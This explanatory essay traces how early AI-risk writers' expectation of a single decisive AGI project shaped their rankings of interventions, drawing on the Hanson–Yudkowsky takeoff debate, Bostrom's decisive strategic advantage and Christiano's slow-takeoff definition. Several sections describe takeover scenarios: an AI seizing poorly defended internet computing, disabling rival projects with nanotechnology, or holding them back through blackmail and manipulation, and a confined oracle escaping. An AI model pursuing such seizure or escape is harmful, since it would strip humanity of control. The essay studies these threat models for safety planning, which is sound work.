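# How the expectation of one decisive AGI project shaped early rankings of AI risk interventions

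## The early list of interventions and who drew it up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, rather than a single task such as chess. Between about 2006 and 2014, a small group of writers and researchers argued that AGI could lead to human extinction and asked what people could do about it in advance. Many of them expected one AI project to pull ahead of the rest of the world within days or months. That expectation affected which actions seemed worth funding, because some become more valuable and others less valuable if a single project decides the outcome.

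Anyone who accepted the argument around 2010 faced a problem of allocation. The money was scarce and the people scarcer. Should a donor pay for mathematicians, for a conference, or for work on a treaty? Charity evaluators had no method to offer. When a reader remarked on the blog of GiveWell (2010), an American organisation that recommends charities on evidence of results, that "Friendly AI" did not suit its standard methodology, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky agreed and called the methodology a work in progress. (Friendly AI means an AI that has goals good for humans from the start and keeps them when it modifies itself.)

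### The intelligence explosion and the two institutes

The worry rests on what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he argued that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that each advance makes AI systems better at research, which speeds up progress, but that the easy improvements come first, which slows it down. They gave two main reasons to expect fast progress. First, if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. Second, humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation, which leaves a lot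 of room for greater intelligence. They wrote that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures.

In this account, an AI could harm humans without malice, because an AI with almost any goal can use the matter and energy they need to live. Salamon argued in her 2009 talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion* that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. She added that people have to get it right the first time.

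Anna Salamon and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The other centre of this work was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Both were still small in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put their budgets at about $1 million a year each.

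The two institutes saw the risk differently. FHI also studied nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and social collapse. In 2012 an FHI researcher explained the difference in a comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a series by Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. He wrote that his colleagues did not accept that an AI would inevitably improve itself explosively and take over. He recalled that they gave each step in the chain (AI this century, explosion if AI, disaster if explosion) a probability between 20 and 80 per cent, with a product of about 10 to 20 per cent, but he could not find the figures. Even so, the comment is evidence that the people who drew up the list differed in how strongly they believed in a sudden takeover.

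### The options

Muehlhauser opened the series with a short list of ways to spend money and effort: a Friendly AI team, research on how to confine an AGI, differential technological development, and raising awareness of the danger. He also included how to reduce the risk of an arms race among his open questions. These five ideas make up most of what anyone proposed at the time.

A Friendly AI team is a small research group that tries to work out how to build an AI with good and stable goals, and then either builds the first one or supplies the people who do. An AI that rewrites its own code might make a million changes in sequence, and the team must ensure that none of them is catastrophic. Testing cannot ensure this, so Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for something close to a mathematical guarantee about what the AI is trying to do, if not about whether it succeeds.

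Confinement, or "boxing", limits an AI's channels to the outside world without changing its goals. The usual example was an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. The FHI researcher favoured steering existing AGI projects towards oracles because people could experiment with an oracle, whereas the Friendly AI approach required getting the theory right with no chance to test it. Another reader objected that once many people knew how to build oracles, somebody would fail to contain one or would turn it into a system that acts on its own.

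Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions* (2012), Muehlhauser applied the idea to research and said that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability. He called this differential intellectual progress. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software, was the standard hard case. An emulated person would have familiar human motives, which is a reason to develop the technology quickly, but the same neuroscience might also help someone build a brain-inspired AI without those motives.

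The institute's main vehicle for raising awareness and funds was the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a donor to the institute, told GiveWell (2011) that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He valued the Summit as a place to spread such ideas and wanted more research that would make AGI development safer.

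The fear about arms races was that companies or states would compete to build AGI and that whoever gave up the most safety for speed would win. Proposals here were tentative. The FHI researcher suggested that AI companies own shares in one another, that investment funds require disclosure about AI, and that there be rewards for publishing interim results.

### What the institute put first

The 2010 paper is the closest thing to an official statement of priorities. It considers regulating and restricting dangerous technologies, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, but sets the idea aside in a sentence or two. It argues that AI promises such large benefits, and such an advantage over competitors, that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce". The institute's "primary approach" had "thus" been to promote Friendly AI. Part of the case for Friendly AI was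 therefore that the main alternative looked unworkable, and that judgement does not depend on how fast AI will improve.

The same authors then listed four research programmes without ranking them: Friendly AI theory; the emulation of individual people with known motivations; models of AI risk and growth that borrow from game theory, economics and computer security; and improvements to institutions. Institutional work covered better forecasting, ways to pool expert opinion, international cooperation and the avoidance of arms races. Their criterion for immediate work was that its benefits should compound over time. They said the institute was too small to do all of this itself and asked readers to send in cost-benefit analyses.

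Muehlhauser was more openly undecided. In *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* (2012), he listed 25 questions "in no particular order", several of which he had discussed in a 2011 essay. Question 7 is which interventions to prioritise. Question 20 is how hard a takeoff will be, meaning how abruptly AI will pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Question 19 is how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could proceed slowly. The head of the institute therefore considered both the ranking and one of its main premises unsettled. He was less reserved when writing for a general audience. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, he described safety research as being in a race with capability research and warned that humanity "may not get a second chance" after the first superhuman AI. He recommended donating to the two institutes and others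 like them, and persuading influential people to take the problem seriously.

These texts state an order of importance but give no numerical ranking. That order can be compared with where the money and working hours went.

The best surviving account of the institute's finances is a set of notes that GiveWell (2011) took in February 2011 from an interview with an employee. Expenses were about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year was $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. The Visiting Fellows programme, which gave promising people room, board and in some cases a stipend, cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, more than a third of the budget. The Summit brought in slightly more than it cost. A defender of the institute later complained that GiveWell had picked the interviewee itself and that he did not know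 the organisation's finances, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Only some of the work the institute reported to donors in 2011 was Friendly AI research. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a fundraising appeal, lists the institute's achievements from the previous year and a half: the annual Summit and two regional ones, a "Rationality Minicamp" that taught clear thinking, seven research papers, and help to the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the singularity. According to one participant's 2011 account, the Friendly AI team consisted of two people, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

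The institute may still have meant what it wrote. The same participant explained that the team's chance of success depended mostly on recruiting more people, and that Yudkowsky wrote his blog posts and his book on rationality to recruit them. By this account, the outreach served the team. Donations do not show which intervention donors preferred. When the institute invited gifts for particular papers in 2010, donors earmarked money for only two of them and gave the rest to general funds.

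### Two attempts at a number

At the Singularity Summit of 2009 Salamon gave a second talk, in which she tried to calculate what work on AI risk was worth. In *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader wrote down her inputs:

| Input | Salamon's figure |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies of something else | 80% |
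| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% |
| We manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% |

The product, 7.7 per cent, which the reader gives as 7, is the chance that current work saves the world. Over roughly 7 billion people, that comes to about half a billion expected lives saved. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that 7 per cent was the chance of the world ending. That cannot be right, because the first two inputs alone give a 64 per cent chance of disaster without safeguards. He did record her conclusion that people should fund the Singularity Institute.

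Salamon then divided the gain by its cost and estimated that $100 of funding saved about 800 lives. She warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but called the bargain robust. If takeoff were soft, meaning gradual, she thought the estimate might be about ten times lower. Few people at the time put a figure on how much the speed of takeoff matters, and a factor of ten is modest beside the uncertainty in the other inputs. Some years later she wrote that her estimate had fallen but was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Another difficulty was practical, since the institute's interviewee told GiveWell in February 2011, when asked whether substantially more money would let the institute expand, that it had no immediate plans for more funding.

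The LessWrong reader drew a different lesson from Salamon's figures. He gave a 20 per cent chance to a world in which intelligence is "fast and conceptually clean" and 60 per cent to one in which it is "slow and messy". He kept her inputs for the clean world and used somewhat lower ones for the messy world. After weighting by those chances, he found safety work about equally valuable in each, at 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. But he argued that work on clean designs, combined with efforts to discourage messy ones, would do harm if AI turned out to be messy, whereas work on making messy AI safe would do little harm in the clean world. He therefore leaned towards work on messy AI, which he thought the institute was neglecting. Other readers objected that the numbers were meaningless, but his argument about which work to choose under uncertainty would hold with quite different figures.

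The other estimate concerned persuasion. It came from an evening's discussion at the 2011 minicamp, and the institute did not endorse it. The model in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011) supposes that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the key insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Let *A* be the chance of AI (10 per cent), *R* the share of researchers whom a hundred good papers would convince (30 per cent), and *C* the cost of one paper ($100,000). Each dollar then lowers the risk of extinction by

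*A* × *R* / (100 × *C*) = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The post converts this into a little over two lives per dollar. With 7 billion people alive the correct figure is 21, so the published result is ten times too low, an error that nobody corrected in a long and critical discussion. Readers disputed the inputs instead. One cut the result tenfold because a careful first researcher would not necessarily produce a safe AI before somebody else built an unsafe one, and a further thirtyfold because few of the converts would be careful in the right way. Another proposed replacing 10 per cent with 0.000001 per cent, which would make wells in Africa a better use of the money. A third noted that reckless projects tend to finish first under commercial or military competition, so assuming a random draw overstates the odds. He thought that many of the same assumptions also inflated the prospects of a Friendly AI team.

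The longest objection, which other readers in the thread attribute to Yudkowsky, was to the premise that it is enough for researchers to be concerned. If it were, he wrote, he would put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of assembling a team. He thought persuading the leading researcher would bring only a short delay before the next one caught up. He did not dispute that a single researcher's breakthrough could decide the outcome for everyone. Their disagreement about how hard it is to make an AI safe led the model's author to favor persuasion and him to favor assembling a team.

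## What the assumption claimed: speed, locality and a single project

Both sides of that exchange shared the single-project assumption, which holds that the outcome depends on the one project that first crosses a key threshold. The assumption contains four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

- Speed: the takeoff is hard, which here means that it lasts hours to months, too short a time for society to respond.
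- Locality: one system or team gains far more than the rest of the world, including rival AI teams.
- Small origins: the leader starts as a handful of people with a new insight and does not need large capital.
- Dominance: the leader can then stop or overrule everyone else. Bostrom's term for a lead of that size is a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky came close to holding all four. In late 2008, near the end of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*, without arguing for them. He expected an AI to become able to keep improving itself, and then to quickly approach the limits of its hardware. He thought a small pool of programmers would be enough to teach it. He also thought that the architecture of the mind mattered most, and that good architecture came from deep insights.

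He held the claim about speed least firmly. He measured time in serial operations, the steps a processor performs one after another. A 2-gigahertz chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of them in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered the range between those figures narrow. He thought a takeoff would probably look fast to a human, but he wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

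### Three cases that separate the claims

Takeoff would be fast but not local if AI capability doubled every few weeks and every serious company kept up, because engineers changed jobs and everyone bought the same chips. Hanson expected something close to this. In the posts that MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky described the result as an economy that doubles every month, but Hanson expected the gains to spread widely.

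A slow takeoff can still leave one winner. Commenting on Yudkowsky's list of positions, Hanson remarked that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another reader asked what would happen when an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's goals. A slow local takeoff therefore depends on secrecy, or some other barrier that holds rivals back for years, much more than a takeoff that lasts a weekend does.

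A team could also win a fast, local takeoff and still be unable to stop its rivals. Its AI might become superb at mathematics and programming within a week while the team has no weapons, factories or authority over others. A second team could then repeat the discovery six months later. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, invited readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to discuss such leads, and they argued about the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The United States did not try, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

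A third reader pointed out that a country would probably refuse even odds of supremacy or destruction, but an AI without human caution might accept them. Dominance thus depends on how much the leader will risk as well as on the size of its lead. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have taken control the same way. Her remark counts specifically against the idea that dominance could start with a small group. The bomb came from a new insight, but it also took an enormous amount of capital.

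### The 2008 debate on locality

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of their debate on whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. The company has found tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable.

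He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who understood in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, while a team working alone has to find them all itself.

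Hanson also listed the conditions under which the best competitor in an industry pulls far ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if whoever arrives first can easily seize and defend something valuable. Leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Trade also narrows it, because a firm that buys its inputs from others passes some of its gains on to them. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

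Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list and added several, most importantly recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Until now, he argued, whatever did the improving had stayed almost fixed. Natural selection produced cats without much change in how it works, and humans produced science without redesigning the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements.

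He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, the distance *x* grows linearly (d*x*/d*t* = *c*). If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*), the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI either to fall below some threshold and be too weak to improve itself, or to exceed it and rapidly become more capable.

This is a better argument for speed than for locality. Rival AIs would also benefit from recursion, at a similar rate *k* if their designs were alike. One system would pull ahead of the others only if its improvements did not spread to them. Hanson noticed this gap in June 2008, before the main debate began. He wrote that Yudkowsky's theory had implications for growth rates, but that Yudkowsky had not yet said what it implied for "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly a jump in growth distributes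 its gains. Yudkowsky had said that whether such an AI would need to cooperate with others at its own level was "a separate topic".

Yudkowsky's point about spare hardware, which he and his colleagues repeated in 2010, bears more directly on locality. He suggested that one AI might take over the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. Any number of people can use a good design at once, unless a patent prevents it, but they cannot all use the same computer. Hanson's list already included this kind of advantage, under prizes that the first to arrive can grab and hold.

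Yudkowsky used the comparison with chimpanzees to answer people who expected each step in intelligence to be much harder than the last. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the line that led to humans, and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further gain. He also thought people overlook how much depends on the brain, since telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment does not produce a scientist. If so, a change in the design of a mind could matter far more than any tool or method. But this evidence comes from a process that took millions of years, and it has no bearing on how far ahead one AI team would get of another with similar machines.

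Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but in his figures the three increases were similar in size. The theory also seemed to imply that writing caused farming, although few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little to help them grow crops. Hanson guessed that industry depended mainly on networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy had reached a certain size. He did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

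Yudkowsky rejected the comparison itself, writing that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in a single category very nearly assumed the conclusion. He would compare the arrival of recursive AI only to the dawn of life, and he admitted that his own analogies were good at best for qualitative predictions. Neither man could measure how much of an AI's improvement would come from its own work and how much from the world around it, which would have decided the matter.

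### Bostrom on speed and decisive advantage

Bostrom gave that quantity a name in 2014. He called the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, another of Grace's posts for the reading group, summarises his model in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so the forecast depends entirely on how these two quantities change. If effort grows in step with the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows linearly.

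Bostrom expected effort to rise, at first because success attracts investment and after the crossover because the AI adds its own work. He thought recalcitrance might fall, since an AI could read what humans had written and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one (decades or centuries). Other writers use these labels differently. Bostrom would call a two-year takeoff moderate. His colleagues Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow, because they contrast takeoffs lasting days, weeks or months with those lasting years or decades. Yudkowsky would still have counted it as a foom.

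Grace was not persuaded by the argument, because she doubted that a project would come anywhere near the crossover soon after reaching human level. Her example was Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of their working time, so its next improvement comes only slightly sooner. To reach the crossover, a project has to supply most of its own inputs, and almost no organisation does. Grace also applied this to locality. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast.

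Another participant doubted the surpluses, asking why an AI that can read very quickly would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and why its builders would have left cheap and useful hardware unbought. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection to the idea that researchers would develop a promising design on primitive machines for years and scale it up only at the end. The objection applies equally to the hardware surplus in Yudkowsky's argument. A surplus can last until the end if weaker systems cannot use it at all, but that requires an explanation of why the ability to use it appears so suddenly.

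Bostrom explained this by suggesting that one key insight might elude programmers for a long time, and that once somebody found it, the AI could leap from below human level to far above it. This is also the best argument that the AI could come from a small project, because a single insight can occur to anyone. Bostrom thought that AI research required only a personal computer, whereas brain emulation would need expensive equipment. The *Critique* calls the idea of a single missing insight grossly implausible and at odds with the field's slow, steady progress.

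Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. He thought a project could gain one without a takeoff of minutes or days. A reader's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as saying that the leading project may gain such an advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because growth speeds up after the crossover. A lead of months might then be enough.

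### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Hanson had expected the first AIs to be copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, and his version of the gradualist case came to look dated. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then became the leading gradualist, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own.

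*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) called a breakthrough within a small group fast takeoff, and a continuous acceleration spread over the economy or a large firm slow takeoff. The labels refer to speed, but the descriptions also cover locality and small origins. Christiano's formal test concerns only speed. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

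Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion very likely but disputed the order of events. He argued that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the full version, and that a slightly worse AI would bring almost as much growth and military power. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* he wrote that the disagreement was mostly about the period before powerful AGI, because he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. If he was right, the first project to build a superhuman AI would face rivals that already had something close to it, which also weakens the case that one project would dominate.

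Supporters of a fast takeoff expect the weaker systems to matter much less. In comments published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to how Christiano had presented the dispute. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place the large effects of AI in the future, even if well before superintelligence.

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI can improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because a sector barely affects total output until it is large. For example, if the rest of the economy stays at 100 units while a tiny AI sector doubles every six months, output first doubles within one year when it goes from 150 to 300. In the four years before that, it rises only from about 100 to 150, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.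 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, later measured takeoff instead as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Neither measure specifies how many projects take part.

### What a lead is worth at different speeds

Simple arithmetic shows why so many people nevertheless treated speed and locality as one question. The following case is purely illustrative. Two projects follow the same path, one of them *L* months behind the other, and the capability of each doubles every *D* months. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

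2^(*L*/*D*).

With a lead of seven weeks, the ratio depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Time in which capability doubles | Leader compared with follower |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 to 1 |
| Four months | 1.3 to 1 |
| One month | 3 to 1 |
| One week | 128 to 1 |

The lead is seven weeks in every row. With weekly doublings, that lead makes a project 128 times as capable as its nearest rival, so it may have no real rival. Anyone who expected weekly doublings therefore had a reason to expect a local takeoff too, even if the leader was only slightly ahead at the start. With doublings every four months, a project seven weeks ahead is only 1.3 times as capable, which is enough for a good product, and it would need to be 28 months ahead to be 128 times as capable.

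The formula leaves out most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Leaks and trade shorten *L*, as Hanson expected. Recursion shortens *D* for the leader first, which makes the ratio larger than the formula gives. Capability also has no agreed unit, so a ratio of 128 to 1 does not translate directly into power.

A project could also lead its nearest rival without being able to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion under Grace's post, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what it needed. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force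 than to seize other people's.

A 10,000-fold rise takes a little over 13 doublings. That would take about three months at one doubling a week, but nearly four and a half years at one every four months, long enough for governments and competitors to respond. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

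## How a first-mover effect puts one team's work ahead of broad reform

If the first project decides everyone's future, a donor may do more good by helping one team get its AI right than by spending decades changing how the whole world builds AI. Yudkowsky worked out this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006) and published in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky, 2008). Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* later listed it among a few core readings, so it probably reached most of the people comparing interventions in 2012.

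### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

- A local strategy needs one concentrated effort, with enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way, such as most of a country's legislators, most of its voters or most states in the United Nations.
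- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single person or small group that refuses can cause a catastrophe.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and remarked that people propose them anyway. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to build a movement from nothing, turn it into a recognised force in public policy and defeat the opposing factions. They also need luck and a public willing to listen. History books make such efforts look more promising than they are, because historians mostly write about movements that achieved something. He advised people not to start a movement unless they would give their whole lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough. Raising $100 million for a local project is hard too, but he thought it vastly easier than changing politics across the world.

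Yudkowsky applied the same classification to technologies. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping one usually requires unanimity. Because this classification doesn't depend on how AI develops, he had a reason to prefer local work before he made any claim about takeoff. The first-mover effect gave him a reason to think that local work could be enough.

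### The four scenarios

In Yudkowsky's account, which strategy can succeed depends on what a single AI can do. He described four scenarios and gave two assumptions for each.

| Scenario | First assumption | Second assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself. | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people against a minority of unfriendly ones. |
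| Easy local | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself. | One Friendly AI, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. |
| Difficult local (first-mover effect) | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. | The first AI past that threshold, if it is Friendly, can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or can secure humanity's future in another way. |
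| Unanimous | One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs. | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another, or find another way out. |

The majoritarian scenario resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when people who broke the rules could do damage but could not destroy civilisation. Most AI researchers do not want to build an unfriendly AI. Once someone knew how to build a stable Friendly one, others would learn to do the same. Laws could require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or could penalise those whose AIs caused harm. Some projects would still go wrong, but the rest of the world would survive them.

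The easy local scenario could hold if institutions could tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people could take back. In the unanimous scenario humanity is doomed, and Yudkowsky was glad to find it improbable. He compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He made the same objection to building AIs that choose not to grow beyond a fixed limit, because they don't reduce the danger unless they can defeat or prevent AIs that have no limit.

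According to Yudkowsky, whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe depends on which AI designs are possible, and people can't choose that. Even if a government passed an excellent law, majoritarian strategies, which rely on most people cooperating, might still fail.

His scheme leaves out the case in which a handful of projects lead and none is far ahead. An agreement among five companies is not a local effort, but it involves far fewer people than a political movement and does not require every researcher on Earth to comply.

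### What counts as a first mover

Yudkowsky defined a first-mover effect as a situation where the outcome for all intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence. He gave three examples, each with a different threshold.

In one of Yudkowsky's three examples, an AI reaches the point where self-improvement sustains itself, and becomes superintelligent within weeks. There are so few other projects that none reaches that point before the leader can overcome all opposition. In another, two AIs are almost equally advanced. One solves protein folding (how a chain of amino acids takes its shape) three days before its rival, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those hours to shut down the rival's research. Yudkowsky called the threshold here rapid infrastructure, meaning the ability to build things in the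 physical world very quickly. In the third, an AI takes over the internet's computers, as in the scenario he described to Hanson, and then holds back rival projects through economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

These examples depend on different facts. In the nanotechnology race, the leading project needs hardly any lead, so evidence that rival labs are only weeks apart would not rule this example out. But the project does need a technology that can disable every competitor within hours. The example of self-sustaining improvement requires no such technology at the start, but it fails if many projects are at about the same level.

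To show why he expected sharp jumps, Yudkowsky pointed to the arithmetic of self-improvement, as well as to the spare hardware and the comparison with apes that he also used against Hanson. Suppose that each improvement to an AI leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about

1 / (1 − *k*) ≈ 1,700

before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. A tiny difference in design could therefore separate a program that needs constant human help from one that keeps improving by itself.

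The process can still be slow after crossing that line. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,150 rounds to double. That would take 19 hours at one round a minute, but more than three years at one round a day. Several companies might therefore reach self-sustaining improvement before any of them gained much from it.

Yudkowsky concluded from the first-mover effect that a purely local effort could in principle succeed, because somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once, in one place. But that effort would have to solve an extremely hard technical problem on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

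Broad reform could be extremely valuable even with a first-mover effect. Suppose that laws and professional norms made 95 of every 100 AI projects safe. If every project were equally likely to finish first, the first AI would be safe 95 per cent of the time. Reform does much less in the unanimous scenario. If there were 20 projects, each independently 95 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be only 36 per cent.

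The first-mover effect puts one team's work ahead of broad reform only if reform would come too late, careless projects finish sooner, or laws and norms cannot make a project safe until somebody has solved the technical problem. Yudkowsky believed that political change takes decades and that good intentions are not enough to make an AI safe. These beliefs support his ranking as much as the first-mover effect does.

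### Preparing for the difficult case first

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case, but he did not claim to know this, and he declined to give narrow bounds. He therefore required that a strategy not leave people worse off if no sharp jump occurs. He worried more about the opposite mistake, which is to make plans for slow-growing AI that fail catastrophically if there is a first-mover effect. He gave four reasons:

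- AIs that develop faster pose a harder technical problem.
- An AI designed to stay Friendly under extreme conditions should also stay Friendly under milder ones, just as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. The reverse does not hold.
- Sharp jumps run against everyday intuition. It is more natural and more comforting to picture an AI as a very clever human, and this picture conveniently demands less of the designers.
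- His best guess was that the curve of intelligence does contain sharp jumps.

He therefore aimed to make the first AI Friendly. If the jumps did not come, he thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the technical work done to prepare for the extreme case should still have left people better off.

Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about enhancing human intelligence. Some people hoped that enhanced humans would one day solve Friendly AI better than anyone could now. He would have welcomed that, but he refused to stop work and wait for it, because waiting fails if enhancement takes longer than building an AI.

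This hedge works only if the technical work is useful in a slow world and if there is still time to change strategy.

The bridge comparison is a good argument about a finished design, but a team could spend ten years on a theory of stable goals and never complete it. A partial theory might be of no use to developers who need something that works now.

The work also has to suit the kind of AI that people build. Yudkowsky wrote that users of neural networks cannot tell how the networks reach their decisions, and that evolutionary programming does not preserve a program's goal exactly. He thought these techniques were basically unsuited to Friendly AI. In the worst case he imagined, people could combine mature, powerful techniques into an unfriendly AI but could not use them for a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of research. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks.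 In a world of many competing companies, few would adopt a safety method that required all developers of these systems to start again, so a very strict standard may be less useful there than a modest one.

Trained people are more likely to be useful whether AI grows quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky cited a rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of effort. He concluded that people who hope to make progress on Friendly AI should train full-time well before anyone urgently needs them. If AI grew slowly, they could apply much of what they had learned to ordinary systems, even if their original designs proved useless.

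Switching to broad reform late looks harder, because nobody can confirm that AI is growing slowly until it has grown for some time. If a political movement needs 20 years, and slow growth becomes evident 8 years before the rules have to be in force, a movement that starts then will be 12 years late. Lawyers, diplomats and organisers also need years to learn their work, but Yudkowsky used the ten-year rule only to argue for an early start on technical research. A movement that began when his chapter appeared in 2008 would have had 18 years by 2026.

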